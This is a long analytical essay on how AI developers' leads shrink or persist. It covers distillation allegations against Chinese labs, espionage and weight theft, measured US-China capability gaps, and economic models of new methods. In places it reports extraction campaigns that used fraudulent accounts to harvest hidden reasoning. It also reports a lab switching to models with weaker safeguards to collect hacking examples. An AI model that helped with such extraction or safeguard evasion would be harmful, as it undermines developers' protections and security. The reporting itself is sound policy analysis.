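Security could also change δ, which may matter a great deal when the leader accelerates. The AI Futures Project warns that American companies are far from being able to keep out a hostile state, so if they race to superhuman AI now, China could have it almost immediately afterwards. It argues that slowing research while rushing to improve security might leave the United States with a larger lead when superhuman AI arrives. Anthropic's hope for a lead of 12 to 24 months also depends partly on stopping distillation. A leader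 that speeds up while δ is high gives its follower more to copy every month, so it would keep more of its gains by reducing δ first.

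## How followers copy leaders, from publication to espionage

The diffusion rate combines every kind of copying in a single number. A developer can copy its rivals by reading their papers, studying their products, training on their models' answers, hiring their staff or stealing their secrets. Faster research could make some of these methods more useful and others less so.

### Papers, open weights and products

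Developers who read a published paper can learn a method without repeating the failed experiments behind it, but they still have to make the method work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

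When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, anyone can download them and run or adapt the model straight away. The download doesn't include the training data or instructions for building a better model. Some American companies use Chinese open models. Nearly 200 American startups have urged their government not to cut off their access to these models, according to a statement by China's Ministry of Commerce, which CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Open weights mainly help companies that are further behind, because a developer with a better model gains little from downloading a worse one.

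A product can reveal an idea even if its maker publishes nothing about how it works. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several rivals built their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because rivals work much harder on a breakthrough once they know it is possible. They still have to work out the details and then train a new model.

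Epoch AI doubts that these spillovers can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests they can't simply reuse other companies' results. Leaders also learn from followers, especially those that publish.

### The distillation allegations

Distillation passes on a stronger model's behaviour, such as how it reasons through a problem, writes code or uses tools, but does not reveal its weights or how its developer trained it. American companies forbid competitors from training on their models' outputs, and they hide much of the models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, OpenAI accused it of obtaining this hidden reasoning, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter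 for Chinese LLMs?*

The allegations grew much larger in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and a third Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its reply) with its Claude models. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese developers.

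| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million, in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000, in 20 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
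| SenseTime | None | No count |

The September counts add up to about 190 million. The periods differ, and Anthropic may have become better at detecting these campaigns, so the increase does not show how much the copying itself grew.

The US government made similar accusations. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop its new open-weight model, Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Two months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

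OpenAI then accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (Downing, 2026) reports that OpenAI had logged 16,000 attempts to extract hidden reasoning across 4,000 accounts. But Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence of the link to Moonshot. In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had declined to confirm that Kimi K3 was made through distillation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

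The accused companies have said little. None of the three named in February had responded by the time TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In June, when Anthropic first accused Alibaba, the company did not answer questions from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a widely used technique and said the charge was meant to hold China back (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

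China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the accusations about Kimi K3 in a statement that CSET translated. The ministry said that the United States had no evidence and was applying a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models had followed American ones too quickly for distillation to explain them.

### How much does distillation explain?

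Large numbers of exchanges show that Chinese developers wanted American outputs, but they don't show how much the outputs improved Chinese models. The American agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 to train later versions of V3, but that wouldn't explain the agencies' dates.

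The agencies say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably arrived too late to make a difference (Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*). Anthropic's September report doesn't settle this, since most of the Moonshot traffic it describes in detail went to Opus, a less capable model than Fable.

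Lambert had earlier estimated how much training data the February exchanges could have provided. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax would together have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. By comparison, Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, used about 20 billion tokens at the stage where such data is most useful. He concluded that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges could meaningfully improve a model, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 would have a negligible effect.

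The September figures weaken that second conclusion, because DeepSeek's count was about 80 times higher. On the same assumption, Alibaba's exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Not all of this would be new training data, though. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

Distillation may also be limited in what it can teach. Lambert argues that it mainly helps at the start of the process that turns a base model into a useful one. After that, the model improves through reinforcement learning on its own attempts, which now accounts for more of the final performance than it used to. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, adds that DeepSeek trained one reasoning model in 2025 without any examples of reasoning to start from, which worked but was less efficient. The post also argues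 that Chinese companies could pay experts to write examples, as American companies do, but distil because it is cheaper.

All three parties have a stake in the matter. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, Zyphra distils other companies' models, and Lambert has built open models.

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs by several times, but probably not tenfold. In its examples, performance depends heavily on the size of the distilled model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, while one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distilled models may do better on the tests their developers have in mind than on other work.

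If distillation cut the compute a follower needs by a factor of three, it would shorten the follower's lag by nearly six months when effective compute grows tenfold a year, but by less than three months when it grows a hundredfold a year. So distillation could explain much of why an American lead is short without being the main source of Chinese progress. If American companies managed to stop it, the lead should grow, but Chinese developers would still have their own research. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts only a temporary setback, worst for the independent developers, because large companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of their own data.

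### Staff, secrets and stolen weights

People who change jobs carry knowledge that companies do not publish, including which experiments failed. They can use it soon after they arrive, but nobody can remember every detail of a large training system, and they can't legally take the code or data with them.

Staff move both to and from the leading developers. Epoch AI mentions researchers who left OpenAI for Mistral, a French developer with less compute, and others who left universities for the largest companies. The leaders pay more, with junior research scientists earning around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The difference is still about twofold after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Hiring therefore probably spreads knowledge among American companies more than it carries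 knowledge to China, but this evidence is made up of examples and salaries rather than a count of who moved where.

Some people also take documents. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres while working with companies in China. Rivals within the United States make similar accusations. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken confidential material before moving to OpenAI. Stolen files can save a competitor much of the design work, but a chip design is little use without a factory that can make the chip.

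Stealing a model's weights could be the fastest way to copy a leader. A thief with enough chips to run the model could use it immediately, without a training run. The thief would still lack the training data and knowledge needed to build a successor, unless the stolen model could work these out. In the best-known leak, the weights of Meta's LLaMA spread online in 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing them with selected researchers. The leak shows that weights are hard to contain once outsiders have them, but it is weak evidence about how well companies protect models they never share.

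*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways attackers could obtain a model's weights and defines five levels of security. The highest level should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, but the report concludes that companies would need years of investment to reach it.

### Using the leader's AI to overtake the leader

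A follower can also use a leader's model for its own research. Whitfill, who co-wrote the study of compute bottlenecks, uses this possibility to question whether self-improving AI would secure an American lead over China. In Whitfill's thought experiment, OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A fast follower then uses GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and takes the lead without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

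According to Anthropic, Alibaba has already used Claude to help develop its reinforcement learning tasks and to research model architecture, and SenseTime has used it to launch and monitor training runs. Anthropic's *2028* paper treats this use of American models as a separate problem from distillation and warns that it could bring Chinese developers close to parity.

But GPT-8 would speed up OpenAI's research too, and OpenAI would have had it first. OpenAI would also know how it built GPT-8, which a customer would have to rediscover. Renting the model gives a follower research labour, but the follower still needs its own chips for experiments and training. With as much compute as OpenAI, the follower might catch up, and it could overtake if it used the money it had saved to buy more chips than OpenAI had.

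The thought experiment also requires that OpenAI releases its best model or can't stop rivals from using it. People who replied to Whitfill suggested that OpenAI could keep GPT-8 for its own research and sell a weaker general model, several narrow ones, or products that GPT-8 had designed. It could also limit each customer's use, which might be enough if automated research takes a huge amount of computing.

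Leaders can prevent copying more easily if they don't compete closely with each other. Zhipu tried to collect examples of hacking skills from Fable, but gave up because Anthropic's safeguards made the results worse. It turned instead to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, whose safeguards it considered weaker. Followers can choose the least protected of several good models, so a company's restrictions protect it only if its model is well ahead of the others that followers can still use.

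### When AIs hold the secrets

In a later debate about whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Kokotajlo argued that leaks and spying would become rarer as well as failing to keep pace with research. As AI systems take over the research, fewer people know anything worth stealing, and eventually nobody does. A foreign government can't place a human spy on an all-AI team. He also thinks a company could stop its AIs from leaking much more easily than an industry can stop its people, and that a developer further into an intelligence explosion would be much harder to hack.

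Departing staff's knowledge would also go out of date faster. In the earlier example of a burst, a researcher who started a new job three months after leaving the leader would be out of date by 27 months of ordinary progress.

The other participant in the debate agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but thought they accounted for only a small part of diffusion. This participant argued that competitors had probably learned more about o1 from OpenAI selling and describing it than from spying. They also argued that if AI makes designing new technology 100 times faster, it should make copying faster too, because a copier starts with clues.

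Kokotajlo accepted this for a follower with AI as good as the leader's, but he expected the follower's AI to be much worse at the time that matters. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote, the leader's algorithmic progress is running at 100 times its normal speed while a project six months behind still lacks AI that matches the best human researchers. The follower might copy methods faster than people could but far more slowly than the leader invents them, so each method might be obsolete by the time the follower had copied it. His opponent found this plausible and estimated that a six-month lead in such a scenario could mean a millionfold gap in effective compute. But the follower would get roughly equal AI once the leader's software stopped improving, and might then have years to catch up in building robots and factories.

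Both sides' conclusions therefore depend on how far apart the developers already are. Better AI helps a follower copy a leader that is only slightly ahead, but if the gap is large, the follower's AI may be too weak to keep up with what there is to learn. Automation also changes what a thief can take. A spy who obtains a few documents learns a few methods, but one who steals the weights of an AI that does research gets the equivalent of the whole research staff. Leaks could therefore become rare but individually more damaging.

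### Holding the best models back

All the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in September targeted models it sold to the public. It saw no attempts against Mythos Preview, which it had given only to selected partners in April, or against Mythos 5, which was also unavailable to the public. Restricting access seems to have prevented distillation attempts, at least those Anthropic could detect.

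A longer delay between internal use and public release would hold back every follower that learns from products. Suppose a follower relies on copying products and needs three months to train a model using what it learns. It is at least four months behind if the leader releases its models a month after starting to use them, and at least nine months behind if the leader waits six months.

The delay also weakens Whitfill's follower, especially when progress is fast. The table gives illustrative figures, not estimates, for the follower's research speed as a share of the leader's. It assumes that both rely entirely on AI for research and have otherwise equal resources, and that the follower can use only the models the leader has released.

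| Delay before release | AI's research speed doubles every six months | AI's research speed doubles every two months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 89% | 71% |
| 3 months | 71% | 35% |
| 6 months | 50% | 13% |

This effect is limited because a follower can use its own AI instead. If its best model is as good as the leader's was six months ago, it has no reason to rent an eight-month-old model from the leader. The leader gains most by lengthening the delay until its released models are no better than the follower's own. Any longer delay costs it sales without further slowing the follower's research.

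Delaying a model's release would also hold back publication, since papers about the model would reveal what it can do and encourage rivals to try the same thing. It would affect open-weight models only if their developers also became more secretive. Epoch AI reports that Alibaba and Meta have shown signs of moving towards closed models, though Meta says it will eventually release open versions.

Commercial pressure discourages long delays. Lambert wrote in February that direct access to models was too basic to the business for any leading developer to risk withdrawing it soon, although strong competition might lead some companies to offer their models only through their own products. Two months later, Anthropic released Mythos Preview with restricted access but kept selling other strong models to everyone else. So far, developers have mainly held back their best models, and followers can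 still learn from the next best.

A rival can learn about a model months before its release through espionage or, while people still do much of the research, by hiring the leader's staff. Delaying a release therefore makes hiring and espionage more valuable compared with distillation. Stealing the model's weights would remove the delay altogether. Suppose a leader is nine months ahead, and a thief takes its best internal model and needs one month to put it to work. The thief then starts its own automated research with the AI that the leader had a month earlier. If the thief has as many chips as the leader and the stolen model can reconstruct the methods behind it, most of the nine-month lead is gone.

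## What measured gaps between developers show

A nine-month lead is at the long end of those that evaluators measured in 2026. Estimates of how far China was behind the United States that year ranged from a few weeks to about eight months, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how people measure the gap.

### The United States and China

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, some experts thought American AI was three years or more ahead of China's, as Chow recalls in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026). Later measurements showed much smaller gaps. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model's score on its capabilities index and found the last day when the best American model scored no higher. By the end of 2025, the gap between the two days had averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest gap ended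 in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. In December 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed o3, which OpenAI had released in April.

Several groups made new estimates of the gap in 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a model that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had released in June. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared open-weight and closed models on hacking tests, as Clark reports in *Import AI 465* (2026). Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, compared the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights and the leading American ones do not, so comparing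 open and closed models largely means comparing China and the United States.

| Estimate | Follower | Time lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight model | 4 months |
| CAISI, April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, all subjects | 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, hacking only | 4 months |
| UK AISI, mid-2026 | Best open-weight models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
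| Mozilla, September | Best open-weight model | 4.4 months |

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, found that Chinese models performed 6% worse than American ones in June 2026, compared with 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%. A report from the Stanford institute that publishes the annual AI Index also suggested that China was erasing the American lead, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

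### Why the estimates disagree

Converting a percentage gap in test scores into months requires knowing how fast the best score is rising. Suppose the best American model scores 80 on a test and the best Chinese model scores 6% less, or about 75. If the American score has been rising by one point a month, the Chinese model is about five months behind. At a quarter of a point a month, it is about 19 months behind.

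The percentage also depends on which test is used. In CAISI's results, the gap between the same two models ranges from zero to more than half.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024, school mathematics contest | 96% | 96% | 0% |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 96% | 90% | 6% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% | 42% |
| PortBench, rewriting software in another language | 78% | 44% | 44% |
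| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking challenges | 71% | 32% | 55% |

The mathematics test is saturated, meaning the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores are too close to separate them. As more tests become saturated, the average gap in percentage scores shrinks even if the follower is still as many months behind.

CAISI reduces this problem by estimating an ability θ for each model and a difficulty d for each task. It assumes that a model's chance of solving a task is 1/(1 + e^(d − θ)). Tasks that every model solves then have little effect on the comparison. By these estimates, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

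Two of the tests with large gaps, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, are hard for developers to prepare for. CAISI keeps PortBench private, and its ARC-AGI-2 questions come from a set that only a few outsiders may have seen. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about level with two-month-old American models on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but only with the eight-month-old GPT-5 on CAISI's tests. Similarly, Zhipu rated GLM-5.2 above Anthropic's Opus 4.7 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Epoch AI warns that its four-month estimate may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests.

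Evaluators can measure different gaps in months from identical scores, because the best score rises in steps. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, which put it between GPT-5 (150, released in August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released in November 2025). Kimi K2.6 was eight months behind if the count starts from the model it had matched, as in CAISI's comparison with GPT-5, but five months behind if the count starts from the model it had yet to match, as Epoch AI does.

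Epoch AI's main estimate is shorter still, at four months on average, because it allows for uncertainty in the scores. It counts an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. If the open model had to have the higher score, the average lag would be six months. Dividing the gap in scores by the rate of progress gives a similar lag of about seven months, since the best open models were 8 points behind on average and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

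A follower also looks closest just after it releases a model, because its lag grows by a day every day until it releases a better one. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a week, Chow wrote that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world that month, but by mid-September K3 had dropped to ninth, behind new American models, according to ABC News.

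Some of the excitement about K3 came from narrow tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). But Moonshot's own results, summarised in scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), show K3 ahead of Fable 5 on only 12 of 35 benchmarks. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. K3 did not take full control of the target in any of 41 hacking tasks, whereas the best American models did so in 20 on average.

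Most comparisons leave out models that developers haven't released, but CAISI's July assessment included Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos Preview. On a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Mythos Preview scored 57%. Including the restricted model widens the gap with GLM-5.2 from 20 to 36 percentage points.

Some of the organisations that measure these gaps have a stake in the results. CAISI is part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI, although it chose its tests for DeepSeek V4 Pro before it saw the results. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called its report partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware. CAISI's estimate of six to eight months is probably the best one for general ability in mid-2026, because it covers several subjects and includes private tests. The true lead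 was longer if American companies were holding back more than Chinese ones.

### The leading American companies

The American companies are much closer to each other than to their Chinese rivals. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, the AI Futures Project imagined a leading American company with rivals three to nine months behind. When it graded the scenario in February 2026, using evidence up to the end of 2025, it found a closer race than it had predicted, with the top American companies zero to two months apart.

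Epoch AI's index supports the shorter estimate. The table shows each new top score from November 2025 to May 2026.

| Release date | Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 |
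| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159.4 |

Anthropic's Opus 4.6 came out on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex and scored 0.6 points lower. In April, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Meta's Muse Spark each reached a level that a rival had passed about two months earlier. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the exact order could be wrong, but none of these companies was clearly far ahead.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's grading objected that it did not name the leader, and doubted that there was one, because different companies were ahead in different areas. Data from LM Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers, partly support that doubt. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen compare developers' strengths across categories after adjusting for each developer's overall level. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer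 and category, the developer did better than its overall level predicted in every quarter, or worse in every quarter.

The same reader thought the public was getting the best coding agents only about a month after the companies did, and one of the graders agreed. If so, released models were a good guide to internal ones at the end of 2025. They have been a worse guide since April 2026, when Anthropic began to restrict access to its best models. A company could now have a lead of several months that public tests don't show.

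Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, settling a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. The timing is only weak evidence of a close race. Companies choose when to publish, so OpenAI may have had its proof for weeks and released it because Anthropic had gone first. Solving the same problem also doesn't show that the two companies are equally capable, since one may have needed far more computing power or may be able to solve much harder problems.

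### Do developers catch up with each release?

Raman, Fang and Chen also use the LM Arena data to study how developers catch up. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* covers the period from March 2024 to September 2026 and looks at 106 occasions when one of 12 developers got a new top-rated model. For each of eight categories, such as coding and creative writing, the researchers compare the developer's improvement with its gap to the best rival just before the release:

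improvement = β × gap + adjustments

The adjustments account for each developer's usual performance in a category and for changes in that category over time. The catch-up coefficient, β, is 0.48 (standard error 0.12), which gives the earlier figure of 4.8 points more improvement for a gap 10 points larger.

Some of this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually low result to be followed by a more normal one. If bad luck makes a model's rating 10 points too low, the model seems 10 points further behind than it is. Its successor, with average luck, then seems to improve by an extra 10 points.

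To measure the effect of luck on the ratings, the researchers randomly split 116,257 user votes in half and calculated each model's rating from each half. They then treated the second rating as if it belonged to a new release. No model had improved, but β was still about 0.10. Their formula for correcting such errors predicted 0.14. Luck could therefore explain between a fifth and a third of a coefficient of 0.48. It probably explains less in the main data, because the same correction lowers β there only from 0.487 to 0.480.

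However, a developer's real performance can also return to its usual level. A developer might neglect mathematics in one model and fix it in the next, whatever its rivals do. To separate this from catching up with rivals, the researchers estimate how a new model's rating depends on the old model's rating and on the best rival's. If developers simply closed 48% of the gap with each release, the old rating would have a weight of 0.52 and the rival's a weight of 0.48. The estimated weights are 0.36 and −0.08 (standard error 0.12 for the second), so there is no sign that a stronger rival leads to a better new model.

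Most of the catch-up effect therefore seems to come from developers fixing their own weak spots, so 0.48 is not an estimate of the diffusion rate δ.

The study has more direct evidence that developers are getting closer together. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top-rated model and the tenth fell by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth fell by 66%. Part of this narrowing may only reflect a larger number of good models, since a longer list puts the tenth model closer to the top. But the number of developers within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4-fold. A 100-point lead means users prefer the leader's answer about 64% of the time. Even this increase might exaggerate the convergence, because users who ask easy questions may not notice the difference between two strong models.

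### What happened when progress sped up

China's lag behind the best American models shrank in months but grew in points after AI progress sped up. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 130 in June 2024. Because progress was so slow, China's 14-month lag when a Chinese model passed GPT-4 in May 2024 amounted to only about 4 points. After reasoning models arrived, the best score began to rise by 14 points a year. At the end of April 2026, Kimi K2.6 was five to eight months behind the best American models, but the gap was nearly 8 points.

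The capability gap had roughly doubled while the time lead had roughly halved. A follower that learned nothing from the leader and took the same path would still have been 14 months behind, which at the new pace is a gap of about 16 points. The actual change looks more like the Nelson-Phelps model of diffusion, in which a follower speeds up along with the leader. But Chinese developers may have shortened the time lead for other reasons too. Zhipu's revenue, for example, has doubled every year since 2022, according to CAISI. We therefore can't tell from this one episode how much of the change came from copying.

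It is harder to tell whether AI's growing role in research has changed the gaps. If it had already let the leaders pull away, the gaps should have grown in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for open models rose from three months and 7 points to four months and 8 points, a small change for such an uncertain measure. UK AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months in most of 2025 to 4–7 months, according to Clark. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, but linked this to export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

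So far, faster progress has not produced longer time leads among released models. This is weak evidence about a much stronger feedback loop, in which even a short time lead could briefly become a large lead in capability. In the earlier example of a burst, the leader makes nine months of ordinary progress every month for four months. A company with a one-month lead would therefore be nine months of ordinary progress ahead for most of that time, and its rival would close the gap five months after the burst began. If the leader waited six months to release its new models, public tests would never show the gap.

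## Whether new methods reset the race or favour the leader

Measured in months, China's lag behind the best American models roughly halved after reasoning models arrived. Copying may explain part of the change, but a new method can also shorten a lead by making the leader's earlier work less useful. A paradigm shift is a change of method that makes part of what a developer has accumulated useless. Developers accumulate research results, code, data, chips, skilled staff and customers, and some of these keep their value through such a shift much better than others.

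### The share that carries over

Let κ be the share of past research that is still useful under the new method. If κ is 1, the new method is an ordinary improvement, and if κ is 0, everyone's research starts from nothing. Suppose that two developers do research at the same steady pace without learning from each other, and that the leader is τ months ahead. The leader starts on the new method h months before the follower, which spends those months on the old one. A share κ of the old lead survives. The leader also gains h months of work on the new method, but the follower keeps a share κ of what it did in the meantime. The lead is then

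κτ + (1 − κ)h

which is a weighted average of the old lead and the head start on the new method. If the follower starts first, h is negative, and the follower takes the lead if it starts more than κτ/(1 − κ) months early. The table gives the new lead when the old one was six months, as an illustration rather than an estimate.

| Share that carries over (κ) | Leader starts 3 months earlier | Both start together | Follower starts 3 months earlier |
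|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.7 months | 5.4 months | 5.1 months |
| 0.5 | 4.5 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| 0.2 | 3.6 months | 1.2 months | Follower leads by 1.2 months |
| 0 | 3 months | No lead | Follower leads by 3 months |

So even if a shift wipes out half of everyone's research, a follower can't overtake the leader just by starting three months early. The formula covers only research, not chips. Chips usually carry over in full, and a leader with more of them can do more research on the new method every month.

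### Does the leader want the new method?

Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether the leader or a newcomer gains more from a new method. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) surveys the debate, which began when Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that an invention is worth less to a monopolist because it replaces profits the monopolist already has. For example, a monopolist that earns 100 a year and would earn 150 with a better process gains only 50 by inventing it. A newcomer that earns nothing today would gain the full 150 if the invention made the old process worthless. This replacement effect depends on the monopolist being safe from competition, so that nobody else will invent the process if the monopolist doesn't.

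Gilbert and David Newbery removed that assumption in 1982. Suppose the old process is still worth using after the invention. The monopolist would earn 120 a year if it got the new process first. If a newcomer got it first, the newcomer would earn 50 and the monopolist 40. The monopolist has 80 to lose and the newcomer has 50 to gain, so the monopolist will spend more on research and pre-empt its rival. This result holds only if the biggest spender is certain to win and there is no other way into the market.

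In Jennifer Reinganum's 1983 model, by contrast, discovery is uncertain, and spending more on research only raises the chance of success each month. Until someone succeeds, the monopolist keeps earning its old profits, so it has less reason to hurry than a newcomer. It therefore invests less if the invention would make the old technology obsolete. If the old technology would still be a close substitute, the result can reverse, and Gilbert says it is easy to construct examples where the monopolist invests more than twice as much as the newcomer.

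Reinganum's model also assumes that past research doesn't improve a firm's chances of making the next discovery. This amounts to setting κ to 0, so we can't use the model to estimate how much of an existing lead would survive.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, models a race in which experience improves a firm's chances and two firms can't both profitably continue to the end. If the follower can never get ahead in experience, it drops out at once, however small the leader's head start. If the research has two stages, a follower that gets lucky in the first can jump ahead, so it may be worth staying in. AI developers a month or two behind the leader have not dropped out, perhaps because they expect chances to overtake or because they think the market is large enough for several companies.

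The replacement effect is probably weak among today's leading AI companies, because they keep overtaking each other. A company that ignored a better method to protect its current model would soon lose customers to a rival that used it. Etro's *Innovation by Leaders* finds that the replacement effect disappears if outsiders can enter the race freely and the leader can commit to its research spending in advance. The leader then invests more than any outsider, and in more radical innovations. Outsiders can't freely enter the frontier AI race because training a model is so expensive, but several companies can already afford it.

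Size also gives the leader a reason to invest. As Gilbert explains, a cheaper production process is worth more to a firm that produces more, unless the inventor can license it to others. AI companies rarely license their training methods. A method that cuts the computing needed for training by a tenth saves ten times as much computing for a company that does ten times as much training.

### Can the leader use it?

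A leader may want a new method but be bad at using it. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, studied the makers of photolithographic aligners, machines used in printing circuits onto chips. An architectural innovation changes how the parts of a product fit together but leaves the parts themselves much the same. Established firms organise their departments and procedures around the old arrangement, so they find it hard to notice when their knowledge of it has lost its value. For instance, an AI company with separate teams for pretraining and reinforcement learning might be slow to adopt a method that merges the two. In the formula above, the leader's κ would then be lower than the follower's. This argument depends on the knowledge being built into the organisation, so it applies much less to a leader whose researchers can regroup in a week.

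In a 1986 article, summarised in AcaWiki's *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson distinguished competence-enhancing changes, which build on existing skills, from competence-destroying changes, which make them obsolete. They found that established firms tend to introduce the first kind and new firms the second. A competence-enhancing change has a high κ, so it favours whoever has the most experience.

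Losing old skills matters less if a company can quickly acquire the new ones. Sosa (2011), in *From old competence destruction to new competence access*, makes this point by comparing two breakthroughs in the search for cancer drugs. The leading American AI companies have good access to new skills because they can outbid most rivals for researchers.

### How countries leapfrog each other

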